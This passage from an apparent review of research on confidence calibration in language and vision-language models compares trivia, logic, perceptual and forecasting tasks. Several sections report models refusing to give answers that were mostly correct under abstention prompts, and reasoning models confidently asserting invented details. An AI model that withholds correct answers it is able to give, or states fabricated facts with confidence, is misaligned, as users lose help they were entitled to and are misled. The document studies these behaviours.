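Both models were better calibrated on trivia than on logic, but the trivia was almost certainly easier. The Brier score depends partly on the proportion of right answers, so we can use the study's Brier scores to estimate how much easier. GPT-5.4 seems to have answered nearly 80% of the trivia questions correctly and roughly half of the maths and logic questions.

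That difference in accuracy is large enough to explain why calibration error was higher on reasoning. If GPT-5.4's calibration errors were all overconfidence, and its confidence fell by half a point for each point of accuracy lost, about the rate Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4o, a 30-point drop in accuracy would add about 15 points of overconfidence. When measured after it answered, GPT-5.4's calibration error was only 9 points higher on logic than on trivia, and 12 points higher on maths.

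Claude's results allow a closer comparison because its accuracy on maths, which its Brier scores imply was about 80%, was not far below its accuracy on trivia. Its calibration errors after answering were also similar, at 0.11 and 0.08, a difference well within the margin of error. There was therefore little sign that recall had an advantage when the two kinds of question were about equally difficult for Claude.

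The models' confidence also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones better on recall. After answering, GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.61 on trivia and 0.75 on maths. Written reasoning doesn't explain the higher maths score, since the model already scored 0.72 on maths before it began to answer. In the Atlas, which used different questions, the order reversed, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.78 on factual recall and 0.54 on formal reasoning.

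In an earlier paper, Kale tried to equalise accuracy by keeping it between 35% and 65%. For the five open models in that study, calibration error after answering averaged 0.27 on factual questions, 0.29 on maths and 0.35 on logic. All five had higher calibration error on logic than on facts.

This is less convincing than it looks, because accuracy could still differ by up to 30 points between two sets. Choosing questions by whether the model got them right can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. If a researcher brings its accuracy down to 65% by keeping all 100 wrong answers and only 186 of the right ones, the model will appear overconfident by 25 points.

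AUROC doesn't have this problem, because discarding right answers at random doesn't change how the remaining ones compare with wrong answers on average. The open models' average AUROC was 0.66 on facts, 0.62 on maths and 0.59 on logic. The order is the same as in the Atlas and the gap is similar in size, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't follow this order.

The balancing doesn't seem to have worked for those two models. Of the 24 figures that the earlier paper reports for them, 22 match those in the later paper, which used random samples of trivia and maths. Both models' Brier scores on trivia are so low that they must have got more than 65% right.

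One of the two mismatches concerns Claude's calibration error on logic. The earlier paper reports that it fell from 0.34 to 0.27 after Claude answered, while the later paper reports that it rose to 0.47. The later paper's Brier score of 0.46 fits 0.47 much better than 0.27. If 0.47 is right, Claude's result on logic is a notable exception to the earlier conclusion that calibration nearly always improves after answering.

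Calibration error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so comparing the direction of error requires other studies. Xu and colleagues found GPT-4o overconfident by 56 points on facts from SimpleQA, and Michael and colleagues found seven weaker models overconfident by 41 points on logic puzzles, with similarly low accuracy in both studies. Overconfidence was greater on recall, but the two teams asked for confidence in different ways, which may explain the 15-point difference.

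Kale's analysis of 200 wrong answers seems to point the same way. Two annotators sorted the answers into gaps in knowledge, invented facts and failures of reasoning. The models had been most confident in the answers with invented facts, at 84% before answering and 76% afterwards, and least confident in the failures of reasoning. But some of this difference came from how the analysis defined the categories, because it counted facts as invented when the model "confidently generated" them and counted hedged answers as gaps in knowledge.

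### When written reasoning helps

Kale's ratings before and after answering partly isolate the effect of written reasoning, because both concern the same answer, so accuracy is the same for both. Claude's confidence on maths predicted success no better than chance before it answered (an AUROC of 0.50), but its AUROC afterwards was 0.79. On trivia, the change was much smaller for both models. Attempting a maths problem can reveal a step that doesn't work or a result that makes no sense, and neither is visible from the question alone.

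The comparison doesn't completely isolate the reasoning, because the model also sees its final answer before the second rating. Kale also limited each response to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some longer logic solutions. If so, Claude's poor calibration on logic could reflect unfinished answers as well as poor judgement.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), reasoning models and ordinary chat models had confidence of similar quality on three sets of short factual questions. The researchers suggest that these questions gave the reasoning models little to reason about. The reasoning models' advantage on LifeEval fits this explanation, since its questions did require some reasoning.

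Which model has the more accurate confidence can depend on how confidence is measured. Two Qwen models share the same base model, but only one writes long reasoning. In the Atlas, the reasoning version's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.64. But when asked whether to keep or withdraw its answers, it kept 26 of its 27 wrong ones, while the other version kept 73% of its wrong ones.

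### When it makes wrong answers more convincing

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that reasoning can make a model less likely to abstain when it lacks the answer. When models reasoned for longer about factual questions, they answered more of them and gave more false answers. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", but 2005 was wrong. With more reasoning, false answers tended to appear earlier and recur more often, and the model often supported them with invented details.

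*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a theory of why this could happen. In this theory, a model makes a first guess and then writes reasoning that depends on it. Its confidence rises with the share of the reasoning that agrees with the guess. If the model never changes its guess, its chance of being right is fixed from the start, but its confidence can keep rising as it writes more supporting text.

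This resembles Koriat's account, in which people are confident when their own attempts at an answer agree. But in his account each attempt is a separate sample of what the person knows. Here the later steps depend on the first guess, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

The theory explains growing confidence only if we also assume that each supporting step makes the next one more likely to support the guess. If every step were equally likely to support it, the expected share of supporting steps would stay the same however long the model continued. The theory also can't describe reasoning in general, since reasoning often leads a model to a better answer. It applies best when the model lacks a fact and can't check its guess.

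*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every depth of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, the error rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. The researchers note that people also tend to become more confident when given more time to think, even if their answers don't change.

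To judge how reasoning affects confidence, we need to look at both right and wrong answers. If reasoning raised confidence by 7 points on wrong answers and by 20 on right ones, confidence would separate the two better, but looking only at the wrong answers would make reasoning seem more harmful than it is. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Sha and others in which long reasoning improved accuracy but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. That study used only tasks in which models manipulate digits, so the result may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

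A related experiment is consistent with the idea that more reasoning does little to make up for a missing fact. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and longer reasoning made them systematically overestimate the experts' confidence. When models could search for evidence, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The models were estimating the experts' certainty rather than their own chance of being right, so the experiment doesn't measure self-assessment.

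### An exam with irrelevant information

*Wrong and More Confident* used a graduate economics exam to test what happens when irrelevant text leads a model's reasoning astray. The exam had 60 microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. Each problem came in two versions, one of which included a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain the answer.

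The passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but didn't reduce the loss caused by the passage. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall but still lost 11.4 points, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode. The difference between the two losses wasn't statistically significant.

When models were asked to explain their answers, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%. But the final answer followed from the reasoning about as often as before, in 85% of responses compared with 86%, so a reader who checked only whether the argument was consistent would have missed most of the extra mistakes. The passage also lowered scores most on problems that the models had rated as easy, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 on those they had rated hardest. Part of this difference arises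 because models had never solved many of the hardest problems and so couldn't do worse on them.

The evidence doesn't establish the title's claim that the models were more confident. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each version from 1 to 10 without solving it, but no model estimated how likely its answers were to be right. On average, models rated the versions with the irrelevant passage 0.18 points easier (p = 0.071), which could be chance. A rating given before any reasoning also can't show that a wrong chain of steps made a model more confident. The ratings suggest that the models didn't recognise the passage as an obstacle, since otherwise they should have rated those versions as harder.

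For some models, agreement between repeated answers slightly reflected what the difficulty ratings missed. With the irrelevant passage, models that reason by default changed their answers a little more often across the five attempts, while models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent. Used as a measure of confidence, agreement would therefore fall slightly for the first group, as it should, but rise misleadingly for the second. Both changes were less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too small to show which answers were wrong.

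## Are multimodal models underconfident in simple visual judgements?

Multimodal models can take the kind of test that psychologists use to study perception. A researcher can generate thousands of pictures of two patches, set the exact difference in contrast between them, and record both the model's choice and the probabilities behind it. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* to find out what their answer probabilities represent. The probabilities might reflect the evidence in the picture, as a good judge's confidence would, or they might be a rough preference score that merely tends to be higher on correct answers.

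### The ideal observer

Their standard of comparison comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to study decisions in animals and people. An ideal observer is an imaginary judge who makes the best possible use of imperfect evidence. Suppose two patches differ in contrast by Δ, which is positive when the right-hand patch has more contrast and negative when the left-hand one does. As in Lisi and colleagues' model of human decisions, the observer perceives only a noisy version of this difference,

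d = Δ + ε,

where ε is a random error that changes from trial to trial. The observer chooses the right-hand patch if d is positive and the left-hand patch if it is negative. Confidence is the probability that this choice is correct, and it depends on the size of d. A value near zero could easily have come from either kind of picture, but a value far from zero rarely comes from the wrong one. For example, if Δ is +1 or −1 equally often and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, then

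P(correct | d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|d|)).

An impression of 0.2 gives 60% confidence, and an impression of 1.5 gives 95%.

Nobody can observe d inside a model, so Kumaran and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the raw score for one answer minus the raw score for the other. If it behaves like d, four things should happen:

1. The model chooses the right-hand patch more often as the evidence for it grows.
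2. The logit difference moves steadily from negative to positive as the evidence moves from left to right.
3. Among pictures of equal difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference are more often correct.
4. As the pictures get easier, the logit difference grows on correct answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

A rough preference score could easily produce the first two signs, so the test depends mainly on the others.

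The observer is less sure of its mistakes on easy pictures than on hard ones. Suppose again that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. When Δ is 0.5, the observer is correct 69% of the time, and the average size of d is 1.01 on correct answers and 0.64 on wrong ones. When Δ is 2, it is correct 98% of the time, and the averages are 2.06 and 0.37. To get an easy picture wrong, the observer needs an unusually large error in the wrong direction, and even then d usually ends up only just past zero. On a graph of confidence against difficulty, the lines for correct and wrong answers start together at the hardest pictures and spread apart as the pictures get easier, a shape researchers call a folded X.

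The models in the study have no ε, because they always give the same picture the same scores. Kumaran and colleagues make up for this with many pictures that have the same Δ but differ in irrelevant ways. For instance, each contrast picture has new visual noise, and each circle in the size task moves by up to six pixels. These variations push the model's internal evidence up or down, as noise in the nervous system does for people. The substitute is imperfect, because these models would repeat a mistake if shown the same pair again, whereas a person may judge it differently the second time.

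### Contrast, size and shape

The main subject was Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It judged which of two noise patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a rounded square was more angular or more round. All four signs appeared in all three tasks. In the contrast task, the size of the logit difference separated correct from wrong answers better (AUROC 0.907) than the true difficulty of the picture did (0.864).

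Kumaran and colleagues repeated some or all of the tasks with two of Google's Gemma models and with Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model. Gemini assigns almost all the probability to one answer once it has written that answer, so they cut off its written reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for the answer then.

The table shows how the size of the logit difference changed as the pictures got easier, for most of the combinations tested. The units vary between tasks and models, so only the signs are comparable.

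| Task | Model | Slope on correct answers | Slope on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +8.1 | −1.1 |
| Contrast | Gemma 3 12B | +48.7 | about 0 |
| Contrast | Gemma 4 12B | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Contrast | Gemini Flash 3 | +13.8 | −19.1 |
| Size | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +7.2 | −3.7 |
| Shape | Gemma 3 12B | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Shape | Gemma 4 12B | +150.9 | −34.6 |

Gemma 3's wrong answers on contrast are the one exception to the folded X. The study leaves out Gemma 4's results on size because the model got only 50.9% right and mostly favoured one response.

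A bias of this kind can produce a pattern like the folded X, even without noise. Qwen tended to underrate the lower circle, which had to be about 6% wider than the upper one before the model chose it half the time. A noiseless model that subtracted 6% from the lower circle in every picture would be wrong only when the lower circle was larger by less than 6%. Its logit difference would shrink towards zero as the true difference approached 6%, so its wrong answers would show a falling slope. The shape task avoids this problem because Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty from each model's own dividing line between angular and round, and Qwen's bias on the contrast task was small. Those two tasks are therefore better evidence than the size task that the logit difference behaves like the ideal observer's d.

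### City populations and blurred scenes

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Qwen's recall with 50,000 text-only questions about which of two cities has more people. It got 61.8% right and chose the first city 65% of the time. The true ratio of the populations predicted its individual choices poorly, but the folded X still appeared. The pattern was clearer in Gemma 3, which was less biased towards one option.

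In this respect, memory behaved like perception. Juslin and Olsson had argued that human confidence in the two requires separate models, but here a single model describes both. But the logit difference was much less useful on cities, with an AUROC of 0.59 for Qwen. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the population ratio is only a rough measure of the evidence the model uses, since what it recalls about each city varies from pair to pair. Difficulty may also explain the low AUROC, because AUROC tends to rise with accuracy and Qwen got 92% of the contrast questions right.

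The third kind of test used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes containing simple objects of different shapes, colours and materials. The researchers blurred the pictures by varying amounts and asked Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 either whether two groups of objects were equal in number or whether a certain object was present. At any level of blur, answers with a larger logit difference were again more likely to be correct. For Qwen on both tasks and Gemini on the object-presence task, this remained true after allowing for the number of objects, the number of colours and how crowded the scene was.

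However, the models did not show the folded X pattern. As the pictures became clearer, the logit difference grew on correct answers, but on wrong answers it stayed roughly flat or rose slightly instead of falling. Low accuracy can't explain this, since the models got 72–76% of these questions right, a higher share than on the city questions.

Kumaran and colleagues don't count the result as a failure, because the folded X is a prediction about a particular kind of decision. In the contrast task, the researchers know what the evidence is and which answer it favours. Blur only removes information, without favouring either answer, and nobody knows how it affects the evidence a model uses to count objects. In their example of a memory test, a model has to say which of two items it has seen more often during the experiment. If it can't separate this from how familiar the items already were, its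 confidence might be sensible given its own evidence and still not fit the researcher's measure. They also allow that the model might ignore relevant evidence or combine evidence badly.

This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on complex tasks. If researchers can always blame a missing folded X on the wrong account of the decision, it can't count against the theory until someone provides the right account. For now, the results support the ideal-observer interpretation in simple comparisons but don't settle whether it holds for counting and searching.

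### Why the folded X can't reveal underconfidence

All four signs concern how a model ranks its answers by certainty, so they test discrimination, not calibration. Suppose a model gives a set of answers with a logit difference of 1, which corresponds to 73% confidence on a two-choice question, and gets 85% of them right. It is underconfident by 12 points. Multiplying all its logits by three leaves its choices and all four signs unchanged, but raises its confidence in those answers to 95%, which makes it overconfident by 10 points.

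The study's calibration curves show Qwen's confidence after a correction, and this corrected confidence fits its accuracy well. Kumaran and colleagues divided each logit difference by a number T, called the temperature, which they chose to minimize the calibration error. They then tested the result on new pictures. The good fit shows that this one adjustment is enough to make the probabilities accurate, but the original probabilities might have been far too high or too low.

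Such a correction can be large. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on factual questions in which calibrating GPT-4o required a T of 4.1. On a two-choice question, that would turn 98% confidence into 72%.

Kumaran and colleagues also point out that the logit difference could track the strength of the evidence but not its reliability. Such a model would be equally confident in evidence of the same strength whether the picture was sharp or murky, although it should be less confident when the picture is murky. Their tests can't rule this out because they didn't vary reliability separately from strength.

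### Withholding correct answers

The study comes closest to measuring underconfidence when it tests whether Qwen would give its answers to a user. After each contrast judgement, the researchers showed the model the picture, the question and its own answer. They told it to choose A to give the answer to the user or B to abstain, and to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, "although this will disappoint the user".

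Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were correct. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were correct. It therefore withheld about ten correct answers for every wrong one.

Kumaran and colleagues call the model's choices near-optimal, and that is a fair description of which answers it kept. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers. On 91.6% of trials, its decisions matched a rule that withholds the same share but always picks the answers with the smallest logit differences. Two unrelated rules that each withheld that share would agree on about 78% of trials by chance. The logit difference also predicted abstention better than the difficulty of the picture did.

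But the model withheld far too many answers under the instruction. If 91.2% of the withheld answers were correct, at most 22% of them could have had less than a 60% chance of being correct, even if all the others were certain to be correct. The model should therefore have given at least 78% of the answers it withheld.

This looks like the underconfidence that psychologists have reported in people, but Qwen's choices, taken literally, imply a far larger error than most human experiments found. They imply less than a 60% chance of being right for answers that were right 91% of the time, a gap of at least 31 points. When Baranski and Petrusic's students aimed for accuracy, they were underconfident by less than 7 points on the easiest pairs.

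There are good reasons not to take the model's choices as a literal measure of its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues picked the 60% threshold by trial and error, to get enough of both choices to study what predicted them. More permissive prompts made the model keep nearly all its answers, and stricter ones made it withhold nearly all of them. The 87.7% therefore partly reflects the prompt they chose. The model may also have treated a wrong answer as worse than no answer, or favoured the letter B in this format.

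Models can also be too cautious on factual questions. In an experiment on such questions, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. When its corrected confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Given the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B did almost the opposite, abstaining on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. A reworded prompt made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

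Wording matters just as much with pictures. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, asked small models to identify an object in a photograph from four options. One of them, SmolVLM2, got 85% right on clear photographs. When the researchers added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", SmolVLM2 chose it on 96% of the same photographs. When the extra option was "I don't know", it abstained on 48%. Without such an option, models may show little caution. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on videos of moving objects, found that they rarely abstained unprompted when the evidence was missing.

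The abstention test therefore shows that Qwen can distinguish its safer visual judgements from its riskier ones, but it is weak evidence that the model is underconfident in them. Researchers could test for underconfidence by giving one model contrast and city questions matched for accuracy, using the same prompt for both and varying the threshold. If the model withheld more correct answers about contrast at every threshold, the prompt's wording or a general tendency to avoid errors would be unlikely to explain the difference.

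### Stated confidence in clear and murky pictures

No published study appears to have taken the more direct approach of asking multimodal models how sure they are of their answers in a classic perceptual task, such as judging which patch has more contrast or which line is longer. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well models detect patterns of different fineness. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations. Many relied less on a picture when it was blurred, which suggests that they can allow for unreliable evidence, but the researchers did not ask them how sure they were.

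Fauzan and Surya's experiment comes closest, although naming an object also requires stored knowledge. They added artificial fog to photographs in measured steps, reducing visibility from 250 metres to about 2 metres, and asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for two models on 300 photographs. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Visibility | Qwen3-VL-2B accuracy | Qwen3-VL-2B confidence | InternVL3.5-2B accuracy | InternVL3.5-2B confidence |
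|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| 62.5 m | 98% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 93% | 69% | 90% |
| 7.8 m | 36% | 89% | 30% | 92% |
| 1.95 m | 22% | 90% | 26% | 94% |

Both models were slightly underconfident on clear photographs and extremely overconfident in thick fog. Qwen's confidence fell by 5 points while its accuracy fell by 77, and InternVL's confidence rose. This is an extreme hard-easy effect. Confidence that stays near 90% is bound to produce it, so the underconfidence on clear photographs doesn't suggest any particular doubt about perception.

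Whether the models seem underconfident also depends on how they are asked for their confidence. When Fauzan and Surya asked them to "rate how likely it is that your answer is correct", confidence on clear photographs rose to 99% for Qwen, which matched its accuracy, and to 98% for InternVL, which was slightly too high. No wording made either model's confidence track its accuracy on foggy photographs.

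Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found the same pattern with 100 photographs of food. Qwen2-VL-2B's average confidence stayed between 87% and 90% no matter how the pictures were degraded. It was underconfident by about 9 points on the originals, where it got 99% right, and overconfident by 65 points on very dark versions, where it got 22% right.

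Fauzan and Surya report uncorrected answer probabilities, unlike the fitted curves in Kumaran and colleagues' study. At the lowest visibility, four of the five models were close to guessing, yet their average probabilities ranged from 68% to 84%. The fifth, SmolVLM2, was underconfident in light fog, with an average probability of 70% and an accuracy of 86%. In the thickest fog, when it could no longer see the object, it became overconfident, with an average probability of 38% and an accuracy of 25%.

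*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three older commercial models, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on 36 easy questions about photographs. All three were overconfident on average, both on the unaltered photographs and at every level of blur, noise and compression.

Some of the strongest recent models seem to underestimate their accuracy on visual tasks. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) showed models two examples of each of 11 kinds of visual task and asked what percentage of such questions they would get right. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted scores that were 12 and 18 points too low, respectively. But 23 of the 26 open models predicted scores that were too high, and the average prediction across all 26 was 84%, compared with an actual average of 72%.

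GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% and got 87%, so high accuracy alone doesn't explain these low predictions. But the tasks included mathematics and chart reading as well as simple perception, and the models predicted their total score before answering anything. They may have underestimated their abilities in general, and these averages don't show whether they would also report low confidence in a correct judgement about two patches.

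## Does stated confidence fit accuracy when models recognise pictures or reason about them?

Cash and colleagues tested people and chatbots on both pictures and facts. In the picture task, which resembled Pictionary, 164 people tried to name 20 quick sketches by amateur artists, with 15 seconds for each. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They also estimated their total score after five practice sketches with feedback and again at the end. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did the same task 30 times.

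ChatGPT named 12.5 sketches on average and people named 12.4. Afterwards, people estimated that they had named 12.9, while ChatGPT estimated 16.1. Gemini named only 0.9 but estimated 14.4.

The first of two trivia quizzes had 22 questions, each with two possible answers. One asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one major-league home run in 2024. The researchers chose facts that neither people nor models could easily find online. A new group of 110 people took the quiz, and four models took it 100 times each. In the table, overconfidence is based on the estimated total scores, and AUROC is based on the ratings of single answers.

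| Task | Answerer | Accuracy | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 62% | +4 points | +2 points | 0.79 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 63% | +4 | +18 | 0.76 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | +46 | +67 | 0.74 |
| Trivia | People | 52% | −2 | −8 | 0.50 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | +15 | +15 | 0.57 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | +22 | +30 | 0.62 |
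| Trivia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73% | −9 | −5 | 0.65 |
| Trivia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | +7 | +2 | 0.48 |

People showed the reverse of the traditional pattern, with slight overconfidence about pictures and underconfidence about facts. By the end of the quiz they estimated 9.7 right answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 they could expect from guessing at random. The second quiz had 30 questions about an unnamed American university, such as which of two sports teams had the higher grades. People again got 52% right, but this time they were overconfident by 4 points.

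The models were also overconfident after the second quiz, by 22 points for ChatGPT-4o, 12 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was underconfident on the first quiz, but it also had the highest score. The four models' scores on the first quiz differed by up to 6.3 questions and their final estimates by only 3.5, so the most accurate model was likely to look the least overconfident.

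ChatGPT got 63% right on both the sketches and the first quiz, so we can compare its overconfidence on the two at equal accuracy. Its overconfidence was 11 points lower on the sketches when the researchers asked for its confidence before the tasks, but similar on both when they asked afterwards. The model also changed between the two studies, from ChatGPT-4 in mid-2024 to ChatGPT-4o in early 2025. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash took both tests under the same version name, but its accuracy differed too much between them for a fair comparison.

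Doing the sketch task improved people's estimates but made the models' estimates worse. A typical person's estimate was off by 3.0 sketches beforehand and 2.4 afterwards. ChatGPT's typical error rose from 1.5 to 3.7, and Gemini's from 9.1 to 13.5. Cash and colleagues suggest that people remember how hard a task felt, while models have no such experience. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates improved on both quizzes, so not all models fail to learn from doing a task.

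### Bias and discrimination on the same tasks

Gemini overestimated its score on the sketches by 67 points (bias), but its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people's did (discrimination). The AUROC, which measures this separation, is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.85, because Gemini gave only about 28 right answers in 600 attempts.

Both ChatGPT and people had much better discrimination on the sketches than on the trivia. The format of the questions could produce much of this difference, so it may not show that confidence is a better guide to recognition than to recall. Suppose ChatGPT-4o knew some of the trivia answers and guessed the rest. To get 63% right, it would need to know 26% and guess 74%, with half the guesses correct. Even if it gave high confidence to everything it knew and low confidence to every guess, its AUROC would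 be only 0.70, because its confidence would not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. For people, who got 52% right, the limit would be about 0.55. Lucky guesses are rare when someone has to name a drawing, so the limit for the sketches is close to 1.

On this assumption, the people who took the quiz could hardly have done better than chance at judging their answers. ChatGPT's limit was higher, but it fell well short of it. A fairer test would offer two possible names for each sketch, or ask for the trivia answers without options.

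ChatGPT and people also found the same sketches hard. Across the 20 words, their accuracy correlated at 0.87, their confidence at 0.88 and their overconfidence at 0.91. People's overconfidence on each trivia question had no significant correlation with any model's on the first quiz, but it did on the second, at 0.51 to 0.67. Whether a model and a person are overconfident about the same things therefore depends on the questions, not just on whether they involve pictures.

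The other two studies asked for forecasts, one about the Oscars and the other about football. On average, people correctly predicted 3.7 of nine Oscar winners and estimated that they had got 4.3 right, while ChatGPT-3.5 got 5.2 right and estimated 5.8. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average estimate matched its average score of 6.1, but its confidence ratings separated right predictions from wrong ones no better than people's did. Both had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.75 for ChatGPT. In the football study, neither people nor models had an AUROC above 0.60.

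### From seeing to reasoning

Researchers can study what reasoning adds by asking easier and harder questions about the same kind of visual material. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with VideoMMMU, a test based on educational videos. Perception questions cover information shown in the video, comprehension questions test understanding of the material, and adaptation questions require applying what the video taught to a new problem. The models received 32 frames from each video, reasoned step by step, and stated their confidence with each answer.

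| Model | Measure | Perception | Comprehension | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | 75% | 62% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | ECE | 0.225 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | ECE | 0.161 | 0.248 | 0.443 |
| o1 | Accuracy | 73% | 66% | 40% |
| o1 | ECE | 0.204 | 0.271 | 0.470 |
| o3 | Accuracy | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| o3 | ECE | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.092 |

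For the first three models, calibration got much worse as the questions required more reasoning. Accuracy also fell, so this could have happened even if confidence barely changed. If all of GPT-4.1's calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was its accuracy plus that error, which comes to 97% on perception, 97% on comprehension and 96% on adaptation. GPT-4.1 would then have been about as confident that it could solve a new problem as that it could read what was on the screen.

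OpenAI's o3 was less confident on adaptation than on perception. Its average confidence must have been at least 67% on perception and at most 51% on adaptation, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE). GPT-4.1 and o3 were about equally accurate on perception, and also on adaptation, so neither reasoning nor difficulty necessarily causes severe overconfidence.

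Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's good calibration to its training to use images within its written reasoning. The only other model of this type they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, had a calibration error of 0.293 on adaptation, which is better than GPT-4.1's but far worse than o3's. So this training doesn't guarantee good calibration.

*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese exam benchmark, found a similar contrast. Average stated confidence was 97% for GPT-4.1 (ECE 0.482), 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash (ECE 0.338) and only 57% for o3 (ECE 0.177), although o3 was the most accurate. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so Gemini's accuracy must have been at least 59%. Since o3 was more accurate than Gemini, it was underconfident on average, by between 3 and 18 points, even though the exam tested reasoning as well as recognition.

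### Is it reasoning or difficulty?

Some of Xuan and colleagues' other results come closer to a comparison at equal accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 50% right on Visual SimpleQA, which asks factual questions about pictures, and 50% on MathVista, which asks mathematical ones. Its ECE was 0.371 on Visual SimpleQA and 0.466 on MathVista. Reasoning may not be the cause of this difference, because on Visual SimpleQA the researchers calculated ECE only for questions that the model attempted. If the 50% counts unanswered questions as wrong and the model left one in six unanswered, its accuracy on the rest would be 10 points higher, enough to explain the whole difference in ECE.

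They also used IsoBench, which presents the same problem as either a picture or text, such as a graph of a function or its equation. GPT-4.1's average calibration error was 0.216 with pictures and 0.131 with text, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's was 0.431 and 0.200. On the maths problems alone, Qwen's error was 0.353 with pictures and 0.008 with text. Because the underlying problems were the same in both formats, the worse calibration came from having to read them from images rather than from the reasoning.

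Difficulty probably explains this result too, since Xuan and colleagues report that models did worse on the maths when it came as a picture and still often gave high confidence. But the result contradicts the simple rule that models are well calibrated about what they see and overconfident about what they infer. A step that is easy for people, such as reading a graph, can be the hard part for a model.

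In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that require the picture. Qwen2.5-VL 7B got 58% of the perception questions right and 68% of the reasoning questions, so it would be wrong to assume that reasoning was harder for this model on these questions. They don't report calibration separately for the two kinds of question, which would have been a useful test.

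In *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), the same model's answer probabilities were also less accurate on MMStar than on MMBench, an older general test. Their ECE was 0.123 on MMStar and 0.044 on MMBench, and their AUROC was 0.68 and 0.90. For GPT-4o, the ECE was 0.284 on MMStar and 0.076 on MMBench. So the choice of benchmark can greatly affect these scores even when researchers don't ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

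Du and colleagues tested how damaging a picture affects a model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of all the words in its response, including the reasoning. On competition maths problems with pictures, visual noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's confidence by 0.32 on their scale, which isn't a percentage. Breaking the picture into a mosaic raised it by 0.11. They then trained the model on pairs of original and noisy pictures, rewarding it for being less confident with the noisy one. After training, confidence fell by 1.39 with noise and 0.86 with the mosaic.

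The training made confidence more sensitive to picture quality but hardly improved calibration. The ECE fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 on noisy pictures, and the model was still far too confident about the maths even on undamaged pictures, where the ECE was 0.62.

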